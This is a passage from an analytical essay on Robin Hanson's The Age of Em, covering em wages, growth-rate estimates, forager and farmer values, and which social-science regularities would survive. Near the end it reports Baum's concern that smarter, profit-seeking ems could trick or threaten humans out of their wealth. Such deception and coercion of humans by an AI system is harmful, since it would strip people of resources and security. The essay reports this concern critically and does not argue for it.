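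One country's regulations would still fail if employers could move. Hanson told io9 that places with high minimum wages or cautious rules would lose business to places without them, and that the most permissive would soon dominate the world. In the debate he concluded that preventing "free wage zones" would require global governance, and Hughes replied, "Here we agree." Hughes also cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a single dominant authority that could restrain competition everywhere. It might be a world government, a very powerful AI or a moral code that everyone follows. A lasting singleton could limit copying and keep wages high, so Hanson's prediction holds only if none forms. He and Hughes disagree about whether people should try to build one, and neither estimates the odds of success.

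Taxes and transfers would help ems less than they appear to. Hughes supported a guaranteed basic income. Suppose the state gave every em in the earlier example \$1 an hour. A copy could then accept \$1 an hour from an employer and still pay its \$2 hardware bill, so lenders would fund more copies until the wage fell by \$1. There would be more ems, but they would be no richer. A tax on copying would reduce the number of ems and raise their wage, but the increase would go toward paying the tax. A limit on the number of copies could make ems richer if they, rather than the holders of the copying permits, received the extra pay.

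In 1994 Hanson proposed taxing ems and compensating the humans who lost out, which he preferred to a ban. He noted that, per head, this would take from poor ems and give to relatively rich humans. When Hughes called for redistribution from rich to poor, Hanson asked who the poor were, since a clan with a billion penniless members is rich if it is counted as a single unit. Hughes admitted that this was a serious problem and suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

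### How soon wages would get there

Even if subsistence is the equilibrium, conditions could change before wages reach it. In 1798, Malthus argued that population growth keeps wages near subsistence, but English wages began a sustained rise in the 1820s.

The 1994 essay lists several things that would slow the fall. Factories have to build the hardware, borrowers have to arrange loans, and new ems have to learn jobs mostly by working beside people who already do them. At first those people would be humans working at human speed. Ems without good bodies would also take over programming long before cleaning. Wages might rise for a while. In the formal model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do only the jobs that suit them best and make human workers more valuable. Wages fall later, when computers can replace people in most jobs.

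Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two on the calendar, so wages would have little time to fall to subsistence. Growing from a million ems to a trillion takes twenty doublings, or twenty months at the monthly doubling he assumes for the economy. The number of ems could grow faster than this at first, because a large human economy would be paying for a small number of copies, and the wage in a given trade would fall as soon as copies had filled that trade. Changes in values need not cause much delay either, since an em running at a thousand times human speed lives through a decade in less than four days. On Hanson's figures, most wages could reach subsistence within the era, but a year of legal delay or a shortage of chip factories could use up much of that time. He also accepts that many of his conclusions would no longer hold once engineers could redesign minds or build equally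 capable ones from scratch.

### Poverty without hunger

An em earning subsistence wages would not suffer from a lack of food, medicine or shelter, as a poor human may, because a comfortable virtual reality would add little to the cost of running its brain. Hanson also points out, in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016), that almost all animals have lived near subsistence, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago. Caplan complains that Hanson's attempts to calm readers' fears consistently backfire.

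The comparison with the past is the weaker of Hanson's two points. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports survey evidence that people living in poverty do not share some outsiders' romantic view of it. But the people surveyed had human bodies and needs, so the surveys don't count against the claim about virtual reality. An em's poverty would consist of long hours and insecurity. If it earned \$2.06 an hour and spent \$2 of that on hardware, a 5% rise in the price of electricity and computing would leave it unable to pay for its own existence, unless it could run more slowly or its clan helped.

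Hanson argues that clans with many poor copies have shown by their choice that they prefer this to having one rich member, much as parents accept the expense of children. But lineages that accept harsh terms would come to outnumber the rest whether they enjoyed their lives or merely put up with them, so their willingness to be copied is poor evidence that their lives are good.

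## Growth eras and the estimate of a one-month doubling time

Hanson's figures for the typical em's speed, the number of ems and the length of their era all depend on his estimate that their economy would double every month. He puts the industrial economy's doubling time at about fifteen years, so he is predicting growth about 180 times faster. He argues for this rate in two ways, by extrapolating from the growth of past economies and by estimating how quickly factories could make copies of themselves.

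### Three modes of growth

Hanson divides human history into foraging, farming and industrial eras. He associates each era with its own values, but the growth estimate uses only output. He treats each era as a growth mode, a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits this model to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. The economic historian Brad De Long had produced most of them from population estimates, using a rule that links a population's growth rate to its income per head. Hanson replaced the oldest ones with newer estimates that draw on genetic evidence.

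The simplest version of the model adds up several exponential curves, one for each mode. The fastest curve starts out tiny and eventually dwarfs the others, so total output appears to switch from one steady rate to a faster one. Hanson prefers a version that combines an old sector x with a new sector y as

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. The switch gets sharper as a increases. With three curves, the best fit has doubling times of 224,000 years for foraging, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry.

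The last figure is much shorter than the fifteen years Hanson gives for the present economy. In his fit, the change from farming to industry is slow and still under way. The industrial curve overtakes the older ones only in 2020, and growth should keep speeding up until output doubles about every six years.

### From past speed-ups to the next one

On these figures, farming doubled 246 times faster than foraging, and industry doubles 144 times faster than farming. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these factors, it will double every 1.3 weeks (6.3 years ÷ 246) or every 2.3 weeks (6.3 years ÷ 144). Hanson also counts the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as a mode before foraging. Applying the speed-up from brain growth to foraging gives 2.1 weeks. He called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

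The precision depends on the 6.3 years. Hanson, in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, noted that industry is about 60 times faster than farming if it doubles every fifteen years, and 150 times faster if it doubles every six. A longer doubling time therefore counts twice, because it gives a slower starting point and a smaller factor to divide by. If industry doubles every D years, its speed-up over farming is 909 ÷ D, and the next doubling time is

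D ÷ (909 ÷ D) = D² ÷ 909.

World output most recently doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The table lists this figure alongside Hanson's two.

| Industrial doubling time | Next doubling time, from the farming-to-industry speed-up | Next doubling time, from the foraging-to-farming speed-up |
|---|---|---|
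| 6.3 years (Hanson's fit) | 2.3 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| 15 years (Hanson's figure for today) | 13 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 19 years (2000 to 2019) | 21 weeks | 4 weeks |

*The Age of Em* gives a range of one week to one month for the doubling time. The most recent speed-up gives a result in that range only if industry's doubling time is below nine years, far shorter than either measured figure.

The choice of model matters even more. A sum of four curves fits the data almost as well as a sum of three, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. It splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps, and the next doubling time could then be anything from about three weeks to four years. Hanson also tested both models by fitting them only to pre-1900 data. The four-curve model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the three-curve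 model, which Hanson prefers, predicted 22-fold. He attributes its error to timing, since the early data gave an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, nearly the same as the full data did.

Hanson's published estimates changed along with the models. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a mailing list message from June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. In the final version of the paper, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

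### How fast factories can copy themselves

In the second argument, from his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson explains that factories can double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but extra machines are of little use without extra workers. Rich economies therefore grow mainly by innovating. If factories could also make the workers, the economy could grow just by building more of everything.

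Economists call this an AK model. Output is A × K, where K is all capital, now including the workers, and A is yearly output per unit of capital. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate s × A − δ. Doubling every month requires a rate of about 8.3 a year, so each dollar of capital would have to produce more than eight dollars of new capital annually, even if nobody consumed anything.

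Hanson's evidence that this is possible comes from manufacturing. In a passage quoted on Slate Star Codex, he estimates that today's machine shops and factories take one to three months to make machines equal in quantity, quality, variety and value to their own. Another passage, quoted on Bet On It, describes 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long to make, a printer could copy itself in a week, or in five weeks if the other half took ten times as long.

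Hanson estimates a doubling time of one week to one month from past growth eras, and one to three months from machine shops. He uses one month, where the two ranges meet, for the rest of the book.

Other estimates of copying time are longer. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a reference work, estimates months to a year for a machine shop or industrial park. A machine shop also depends on buildings, power stations and mines, which Hanson's figure leaves out. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, includes them in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the equipment and structures each one holds. From these he calculated how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if robots and computers replaced all human workers. With 2017 production methods, physical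 output would double about once a year if the economy reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half.

Those methods make sense when human labor is expensive. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series that gives the calculation in more detail, estimates four to eight months if factories do without offices and driver's cabs, use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and revive older methods that need more labor. An engineer commenting on it had separately estimated that a machine shop would take about a year to copy itself. That fell to about five weeks if the shop ran around the clock, used shorter-lived machines, and had everything made five times smaller, since most industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. Tiny factories would suit fast ems, because they would have tiny bodies.

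A doubling time of several months to a year therefore has better support than one month, which would require machinery that nobody has built. A longer doubling time would change much of the book. If the economy doubled once a year, an em would need to run at about 100 times human speed, instead of 1,200, to live a subjective century in one doubling. An era of 12 to 24 doublings would last 12 to 24 years instead of one or two.

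### A tiny sample and uncertain data

Three growth modes provide only two speed-ups to extrapolate from. Bet On It quotes Hanson's concession that this is "only a weak clue", though he thinks it is worth using because there are few others. Caplan replies in the same post that a much better clue is that almost all fantastic claims are false. Hanson's answer, in the 1998 paper, is that a forecast of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. That is a good reason not to rule out another speed-up, but it is little help in estimating how large one would be.

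Adding earlier growth modes enlarges the sample but makes the estimate less precise. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson suggests that before brains began to grow, genomes doubled about every half billion years. If so, doubling became only about 17 times faster in the step from genomes to brains. Another speedup of that size would shorten the economy's doubling time from fifteen years to nearly 11 months.

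The figures for foraging are partly conjecture. Hanson had only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC: about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. These imply 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or one about every 220,000 years, which is close to the doubling time his model finds. The geneticists he relied on said only that they could not reject exponential growth over this period. But if foraging's doubling time were off by a factor of two, the forecast would change only by a factor of two.

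In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the early data "pretty poor" and checks his model against archaeology. The model implies that growth sped up gradually between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behavior 50,000 years ago. He cites stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artifacts typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they fit continuous acceleration and separate growth modes equally well.

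### A smooth curve instead of steps

In a model of continuous acceleration, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × yᴮ,

where y is output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and output reaches infinity on a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used such a curve to predict infinite world population on Friday, November 13, 2026. Hanson tried the same kind of curve on his output data. It reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%.

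Roodman built a better version, which allows for random shocks such as epidemics, and fitted it to output since 10,000 BC. He estimated B at 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about a third less time than the last. Most of the historical figures fell near the middle of the range the model predicted for them. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047. Because physical limits would prevent infinite output, Roodman takes this result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks.

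The curve has four parameters, compared with eight in Hanson's model, but it also doesn't fit recent history well. It underpredicts growth during the industrial revolution and overpredicts growth since 1960. Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* challenged a stricter version in which the growth rate is roughly proportional to output, so that B equals 1. Roodman objected that this version stated the hypothesis too precisely.

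In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, his colleague Tom Davidson offers an explanation for the slowdown. In the most plausible models, new ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs an ever larger population. Growth accelerates only if more output leads to more people. That link broke when rich families began having fewer children. Ems would restore it, because an em economy could turn output directly into workers.

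Both models therefore allow for much faster growth after ems arrive, but they differ on whether growth would settle at a steady rate. If growth follows a smooth curve, the economy would reach a one-month doubling time and keep accelerating, so there would be no em era with the stable doubling time Hanson describes.

### Bottlenecks

Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. On Bet On It he argues that hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning, slow real economies. He points out that even the places with the friendliest rules, where Hanson might say the em economy will start, still have plenty of them. He adds that natural resources and suitable locations are limited, and that slow biological humans would have to do any crucial task that ems did badly. Hanson listed the objection to monthly doubling in his reply on Overcoming Bias but did not answer it there.

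Kording and Marinescu (2025) model a similar worry in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector (work that people can do remotely by processing information) and a physical sector. AI can expand the intelligence sector very quickly, but physical capital and labor grow slowly. The effect on output depends on how easily one sector can replace the other.

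Hanson's formula for joining two growth modes can illustrate this. If x is intelligence, y is physical input, and a is −1, each sector needs the other. When both inputs start at 1, output is 0.5. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to 0.91, and a hundred times as much raises it to 0.99. Output cannot pass 1 unless physical input grows. Marinescu told Penn Today that wages and output then reach "a strict plateau". Growth would continue if the sectors could fully replace each other, but Kording doubts that they can, because "we kind of need actual stuff".

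The plateau appears because the physical input stays the same. Hanson and Binder assume that robots build more robots and factories, so the physical input grows. The disagreement is mostly about whether machines can take over physical production. Jones and Tonetti found evidence that the spread of automation to new tasks matters. If US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with the same improvements in machines. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) expects an economy with sufficiently general AI to automate every task that is essential for growth, after which growth depends on how fast computing power expands.

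Binder replies to several of Caplan's points. Mining is only about 1% of output, so costlier minerals would barely slow growth. Oil would run short, and an economy that replaced fossil fuels at today's costs would take closer to two years to double. Regulation would cause delays, but a country that refused robots would fall behind one that allowed them. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the rest. This last reply supports Binder's forecast better than Hanson's, because engineers would have over four years to automate those tasks at one doubling a year, but only about four months at one doubling a month.

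Construction time is also a bigger problem for monthly doubling. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days to build, as an example of current best practice. In Hanson's economy, total output would grow about 45-fold before such a factory opened. Hanson expects ems to assemble buildings quickly from modular units that don't last as long. That would help, but ems would have to finish most projects in weeks.

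### Measured growth so far

World output shows no sign of a new growth mode, or of the acceleration that Hanson's fit predicts within the present one. Its most recent doubling, which ended in 2019, took 19 years, longer than the 15 he started from. Even steady exponential growth is in doubt. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found that productivity in many countries rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, so its growth rate tends to fall. This finding weakens the historical argument more than the argument about factories, because an em economy would grow mainly by adding workers and machines.

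Production of some of the machines that a faster growth mode would need is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that pace, it would pass 16 million a year in 2030. But Hanson warns that fast-growing parts of an economy almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them.

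His model is also hard to test before the next growth mode begins. If that mode had arrived after as many doublings of output as foraging or farming produced, it would have begun by 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. In the transition he sketches, the growth rate rises in the first noticeable year by only 6% of its previous value, for example from 4% to 4.24%. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

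## Forager, farmer and industrial values as a guide to future values

Hanson also uses the three eras to forecast what ems would believe and admire. He expects ems to resemble farmers more than people in rich countries do today, with more religion, more self-control and more willingness to accept social rank. The forecast combines a theory about why values changed in the past with the prediction that ems will be poor.

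### The theory and the inference to ems

Hanson developed the theory in blog posts from October 2010, now collected in *Our Past*. Foragers lived in small bands that moved often. In his summary, they worked fewer hours than farmers, shared more, were relaxed about sex, and made group decisions in long discussions where everyone had a voice. Farmers stayed put and worked longer at duller tasks. They were more faithful to their spouses and more obedient to hereditary elites, and they believed in powerful gods who punished wrongdoers.

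Hanson argues that farming required habits that felt unnatural to foragers, so culture had to push people into them. Some of the pressure came from moralizing religion, and some from dense settlement, where neighbors could threaten to shun rule-breakers. Both relied on fear, and farmers close to starvation had good reason to be afraid. Industry then made people rich enough to ignore such threats, and they have drifted back toward forager attitudes, except in schools and workplaces, where they still accept the orders and ranking that an industrial economy needs.

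In a 2017 revision, Hanson gave more weight to safety. People rely on open discussion within the group when they feel safe. Under threat, they turn to strength and personal allies, and demand more conformity and loyalty from one another.

The argument mixes claims of different kinds.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Farmers had more hierarchy, religion, war and fixed marriage than foragers | Observation |
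| Fear, religion and social pressure made people adopt farmer norms | Causal claim |
| Attitudes in rich societies have become less religious and less deferential | Observation |
| Wealth caused this by weakening the old pressures | Causal claim |
| The same pressures will work on ems, because ems will be poor | Extrapolation |
| Ems will therefore hold farmer-like values | Extrapolation |

In the 2010 post *Forage vs Farm Future*, Hanson suggests that religious ems might find it easier to accept deletion when a more efficient version of themselves arrives. He doesn't expect ems to copy farmers in everything, and says they could drop love of land and sexual monogamy. In a later talk, he predicted "a resurgence of religion" among ems, while biological humans, who would be rich, would keep drifting toward forager ways. If so, the two populations' values would diverge as they began to share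 an economy.

### Morris and the capture of energy

Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian, divides the past in the same way. In the Greek village of Assiros in 1982, he saw an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him carrying a bulging sack. One of the students there asked why she wasn't riding, and the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Morris explains both the answer and the students' surprise by how each society captures energy. He argues that each source of energy favors certain ways of organizing society, which in turn favor certain values. The old man had the values of a farming society, and the students had those of a society that burns coal and oil.

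In his review, *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, Hanson agrees with Morris that values differed greatly among the forager, farmer and industrial eras and will differ again in the next era. Morris thinks the next era could begin by 2082, perhaps with brain emulations. Hanson is not persuaded that energy is the central cause, but says nothing else in Morris's book depends on that claim.

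Morris and Hanson disagree more seriously about industrial values. Morris thinks these values are an adaptation to industrial life, as farming values were to farming. Hanson accepts this kind of explanation for foraging and farming, because those eras lasted hundreds or thousands of generations and groups with unsuitable customs often died out. He thinks industry is too recent for that, and most people in industrial societies are too rich to be killed off by poverty. In his view, people's values have always depended on their wealth, and growing rich brought out their forager side. Low birth rates support his argument, since an adapted population should at least replace itself. Morris replied that the rich might still win in the end by becoming emulations that are copied many times. Hanson finds it hard to see small families as an adaptation for that purpose.

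Morris and Hanson also disagree about violence. Morris describes foragers as quite tolerant of it, farmers as less tolerant, and users of fossil fuels as very intolerant. Hanson describes foragers as less comfortable with war than farmers, and sees the modern dislike of cruelty as a return to forager ways. If Morris is right, at least one major industrial value is new, and a return to forager values cannot explain it. Hanson expects ems to return partly to farming values, while Morris's theory implies that they would have a fourth set of values, suited to whatever their society needs.

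Morris does not derive that fourth set of values. Bisin (2017) notes in *The Evolution of Value Systems* that Morris mostly borrows his picture of the distant future from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who imagines uploads merging humanity into a single superorganism by 2045. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Morris's book on the blog Bayesian Investor, hoped to learn how to predict the next change in values but could not work out how to apply the ideas to new situations. Hanson's theory is more specific, so it can be tested.

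### Wealth and values in surveys

Both writers rely on the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family, authority and similar subjects since 1981. Morris compared each country's score on a scale from traditional to secular-rational values with the share of its output from outside agriculture, and less agricultural countries tended to be more secular. But Bisin points out that the relationship is loose, since the share of output accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in countries' scores (R² = 0.24).

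Most of the correlation comes from a few countries where farming still provides more than a fifth of output, and these score as traditional. Scores vary widely among the rest. Bisin concludes that development may help produce secular values but is far from sufficient, and that many value systems are compatible with industry. Values could also influence development, since thrift, a strong work ethic and openness to innovation may have helped some countries industrialize.

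The data are also limited as a guide to ems, which would be poor but would not farm. The poorest countries in such surveys also depend most on farming, so a simple comparison cannot show whether traditional values come from poverty or from farming.

In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), Hanson tried a different test. He asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and then to score each change as a move toward forager ways, toward farmer ways, or neither. Of the changes the models could classify, 89% went toward forager ways in the past century, compared with 59% and 65% in the two centuries before that and 37% from 1400 to 1726. The timing fits his theory, because incomes rose most in the past century. But the models both chose and scored the changes, and they were trained on histories that often present the modern age as a march toward equality,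 so the result may partly measure how people write about the past.

### The lasting effects of farming

Studies of particular crops and tools provide better evidence that work shapes values. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested the old idea that the plough shaped gender roles. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than digging with a hoe, so it gave men an advantage in the fields, and women in plough societies worked more at home. By matching ethnographic records of traditional farming with modern data, the researchers found that people whose ancestors used the plough have less equal attitudes to gender today, and fewer of the women have paid jobs. The pattern also appears among the children of immigrants, who live under the same laws and in the same economy as their neighbors.

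Talhelm and colleagues (2014), in *Large-Scale Psychological Differences Within China Explained by Rice Versus Wheat Agriculture*, tested 1,162 Han Chinese students at six sites. Paddy rice traditionally took about twice as much labor as wheat, and neighbors had to share irrigation water. Students from rice regions thought more holistically and showed more loyalty to friends, though few had ever farmed. Regions differ in other ways too, so Talhelm and Dong (2024) compared two state farms where the government had assigned people to grow rice or wheat more or less at random. The rice farmers were again more collectivist.

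These studies support the claim that a way of making a living can change values. They give less support to a forecast that treats farmers as one type, since growing two different grains in one country produced measurably different people. They also show that values can last for generations after the work that produced them has ended. Similarly, Bisin points out that in models where parents pass their values to children, a society's later values depend on its starting values, so two societies with the same technology can end up with very different ones. The values of the first few thousand ems might therefore shape later em values as much as their wages do.

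### More than one kind of forager

Anthropologists and archaeologists have also questioned whether foragers were alike. Morris allows for some variety. The slides for his 2016 lecture, *Each age gets the inequality it needs*, give separate places to "affluent foragers" such as the Kwakwaka'wakw of British Columbia and to commercial city-states such as Athens and Venice. The Kwakwaka'wakw fished for salmon and did not farm, but they had much of what Hanson and Morris associate with farming, including large permanent villages, hereditary nobles and slaves.

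In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), Graeber and Wengrow give such cases more weight. They contrast the slaveholding societies of the northern Pacific coast with foragers farther south, in California, who rejected slavery and prized hard work and self-denial. Both groups gathered, hunted and fished, so their source of energy cannot explain the difference. The familiar picture of small, mobile, egalitarian bands comes in large part from films and books about the Kalahari. According to notes on the book in Energy Skeptic's *Dawn of Everything Miscellaneous*, some of those groups were refugee populations, so they are a doubtful model for everyone who lived before farming.

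Graeber and Wengrow also object to Morris's attempt to measure inequality in the same way across all of history, which led him to estimate a Paleolithic forager's income at \$1.10 a day in 1990 dollars. They call the attempt laudable but its conclusions odd.

Hanson grants that there are exceptions but says they don't invalidate the basic patterns. That is a fair defense of a claim about averages. But the em economy would be a single, unusual society, so a forecaster needs to know what makes a society an exception. In the Pacific cases, a rich food supply that people could store and defend seems to have mattered more than whether they planted it.

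### Poverty without farms, children or hunger

Hanson's theory implies that poverty alone does not produce farmer values. His review of Morris describes both foragers and farmers as "literally dirt poor", yet foragers did not have farmer values. In his theory, poverty made people easier to frighten, but priests and neighbors had to frighten them into those values. Poor ems would likewise need something to frighten them before they adopted farmer values.

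An equivalent threat is hard to find for ems, who would not face failed harvests or hunger. In the talk where he predicted a religious revival, Hanson also said that one attraction of em life is that ems are "not so afraid of what we'd call death". If fear of death enforces norms, norms should be weaker among ems. Hanson could answer that ems would fear other things, such as exclusion from their clan or a hardware bill they can't pay. That is plausible and fits his 2017 emphasis on threats of every kind, but nobody has shown that a fear of losing computing time makes people religious.

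The evidence on fear is also weaker than it was in 2010. Hanson cited more than 175 experiments in which reminders of death made people cling to their culture's norms. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated one of the classic experiments in more than a dozen laboratories and did not find the effect. Hanson also cited a 2008 study in which people who startled more easily held more conservative views. *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats* (Bakker et al., 2020) did not find that relationship.

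Marriage and land are the clearest cases where the analogy between ems and farmers fails. Farmers had reason to care about fidelity and inheritance because a family's land would pass to its children. Hardly any ems would have children, and few would own land. Hanson still expects ems to marry, because married, religious and hardworking people tend to be more productive today and employers would therefore copy them more often.

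This selection argument does not need the theory of foragers and farmers. It also makes social pressure less necessary, because an em copied from somebody who loves work does not need religion to keep it working. The argument supports the forecast of hard work and self-control better than the forecast of religion. Hanson compares the typical em to a Nobel Prize winner, a billionaire or an Olympic champion. *Leading scientists still reject God* (Larson and Witham, 1998) reported that only about 7% of surveyed members of the US National Academy of Sciences believed in a personal God. Religious belief may therefore be rare among the very best workers, even if it goes with productivity among ordinary ones.

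The first ems would also remember growing up as humans, many of them in rich countries. Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the World Values Survey, argued that people form their basic values in youth and that attitudes shift mainly as one generation replaces another. If so, an em that became poor at forty would keep many of the values of a comfortable childhood, and so would its copies. Hanson instead reads the research as evidence that the same people change their values as they grow richer. He also points out that fast ems would go through a lot of cultural change in a short time. He estimates that a typical em would experience about 2,000 subjective years in a two-year era. He considers even the 10,000 years since farming began too short for humans to have adapted fully to it, but em lineages could rise and disappear much faster than human ones, so a large change remains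 possible.

### Caplan's objections

Caplan, writing on Bet On It, doubts that people have changed as much as Hanson believes. He finds Shakespeare's characters at least as credible as those in modern fiction, and he sees "a largely constant human nature". Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that this was a tiny point in the introduction on which little else depends. He could also have replied that his theory requires a constant human nature, since it assumes that everyone has the same tendencies and that circumstances determine which ones appear. Modern readers can also understand a character without sharing their values, much as Morris could understand the man on the donkey.

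Hanson cites history as evidence of how far behavior can vary within that common nature. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Workers in rich countries today accept being ranked more openly at work than most foragers or farmers would have. The second example complicates his forecast, since people evidently don't need to be poor to accept such ranking.

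Caplan also objects to the way Hanson's book associates forager values with rich, liberal people and farmer values with poor, conservative ones. He says income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated, and that rich people and rich societies are more liberal socially but more conservative economically. Hanson replied that he had just cited studies of the wealth of nations and explained what kind of conservatism he meant. Caplan answered in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that most readers would take "conservative" in its usual sense and be misled.

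Part of this disagreement is about whether to compare countries or individuals. A commenter on Overcoming Bias cited the statistician Andrew Gelman's finding that richer Americans tend to be more conservative while richer states tend to be more liberal. Hanson's national correlations can therefore be real even though Caplan is right about individuals.

Hanson's list of forager attitudes includes support for sharing and redistribution. If wealth makes people more relaxed about sex and religion but more opposed to redistribution, it brings back only some of those attitudes. Poverty might likewise bring back only some farmer attitudes, and poor ems could be pious and still demand higher taxes on the rich. The paper *Luxury goods* presents a model of voting in which people with higher incomes give more weight to their values and less to their material interests, even if their values are no stronger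 or more extreme. Poor ems might instead keep their originals' beliefs but act on them less often when they conflict with their material interests.

### Judging a future by its own values

Hanson expects many readers to dislike em values and grants that they may be right to resist the em future. In a passage quoted on Slate Star Codex, he asks them first to look at the era as its residents would ("See what they enjoy and what fills them with pride") and to listen to the ems' criticisms of the present. In the talk, he said that a visitor from a thousand years ago would probably love or hate our world depending on the first few things they heard about it.

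Alexander agrees that our ancestors would have been horrified by us, and even that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are happy working eighteen hours a day. But he denies that this obliges anyone to approve of whatever values the future brings. He argues that people who say they welcome future values are usually imagining values slightly more progressive than their own. As a counterexample, he cites a science fiction story about an ordinary, prosperous future in which rape is legal. Readers were angry that the author had imagined it. Alexander is willing to call his own values provincial and arbitrary, but he defends them anyway.

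In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that Alexander has a forager's preference for leisure over work and can't see worth in people who concentrate on their jobs. He found this ironic in a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long, careful essays. Most of the people we admire are workaholics, he wrote, so we should be able to value ems who are like them. This is a good reply to the claim that a life of work is worthless, but a weaker one to Alexander's actual fear that drugs and mental tweaks will leave workers unable to think about anything else. To that, Hanson replies that he thinks wandering minds, friendships and even love make workers more productive, so competition would preserve them. If he is wrong about productivity, his argument gives no reason to preserve them.

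Explaining where a value came from also doesn't settle whether to keep it. Morris concludes that philosophers who look for one perfect system of values are wasting their time. In a response that Bisin summarizes, the classicist Richard Seaford objected that treating values as adaptations misses their role in overturning established relations between classes and groups. An em who thought the wage system unjust might be right even though that view would fit the era poorly, so asking ems what they think is useful but not decisive.

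Hanson is also attached to his own culture. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he writes that the return to forager ways created the intellectual world he has "known and loved" all his life. He now believes this drift is weakening civilization, because too little selection acts on our values, and he expects less forager-like societies to replace ours. He is looking for a way to save much of the intellectual world he loves.

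Hanson often says his job is to describe the em era, but his book also proposes subsidies to bring it about sooner and make the transition smoother. Baum calls the case for this "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous". If ems are much smarter than humans and eager for profit, he expects them to trick or threaten humans out of their wealth, leaving people to die out or barely survive. This objection does not depend on whose values are right, since someone could believe ems who report good lives and still oppose the subsidies because of the harm to humans.

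## Which regularities of social science should survive a radical change

Hanson's forecasts draw on findings that range from the speed of light to survey answers. In *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, Sandberg doubts that social scientists can say much about the future Hanson describes except where they have found reliable universal rules, and he thinks even those may leave too many possibilities open. A forecaster therefore needs a way to tell which rules are likely to hold.

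### Four foundations

One way is to ask what each regularity depends on.

| Foundation | Example | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and physical limits | A fixed budget buys less of a good when its price rises | Removing the limit, for example by making the good free |
| Selection among competitors | Firms that keep losing money disappear | Weak competition, bailouts, or conditions that change before the losers have gone |
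| Institutions | Auctions with binding bids usually sell goods to the people who value them most | New rules, or nobody to enforce the old ones |
| Human psychology | People tire after an hour's work | Different minds, or similar minds with a different upbringing |

Regularities further down the table should be less dependable, because they require more to stay the same. The delay on a signal depends only on distance and the speed of light. Selection also requires competitors who differ and losers who drop out, though nobody has to intend the result. An institution requires people who keep its rules, but those people can be very different from one another. A psychological finding requires a particular kind of mind, and often particular surroundings.

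Ems are a partial exception. Hanson assumes that engineers copy brains almost unchanged, but ems would have to invent new laws about copying and ownership, so at first it is safer to predict that ems will get tired than to predict the terms of their contracts.

### Demand from random shoppers

Economists usually derive the law of demand, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, by assuming that shoppers choose whatever they like best. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Gary Becker showed that the law also holds on average for shoppers who choose at random.

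Peck's *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (2006) gives a short proof. A shopper with income I spends a random share α of it on one good, say tea, which costs p per unit, and the rest on another, say rice. The shopper buys αI ÷ p units of tea. In Becker's version, every share from zero to one is equally likely, so the average share is one half.

| | Budget | Price of tea | Price of rice | Average tea bought | Average rice bought |
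|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | \$100 | \$5 | \$4 | 10 | 12.5 |
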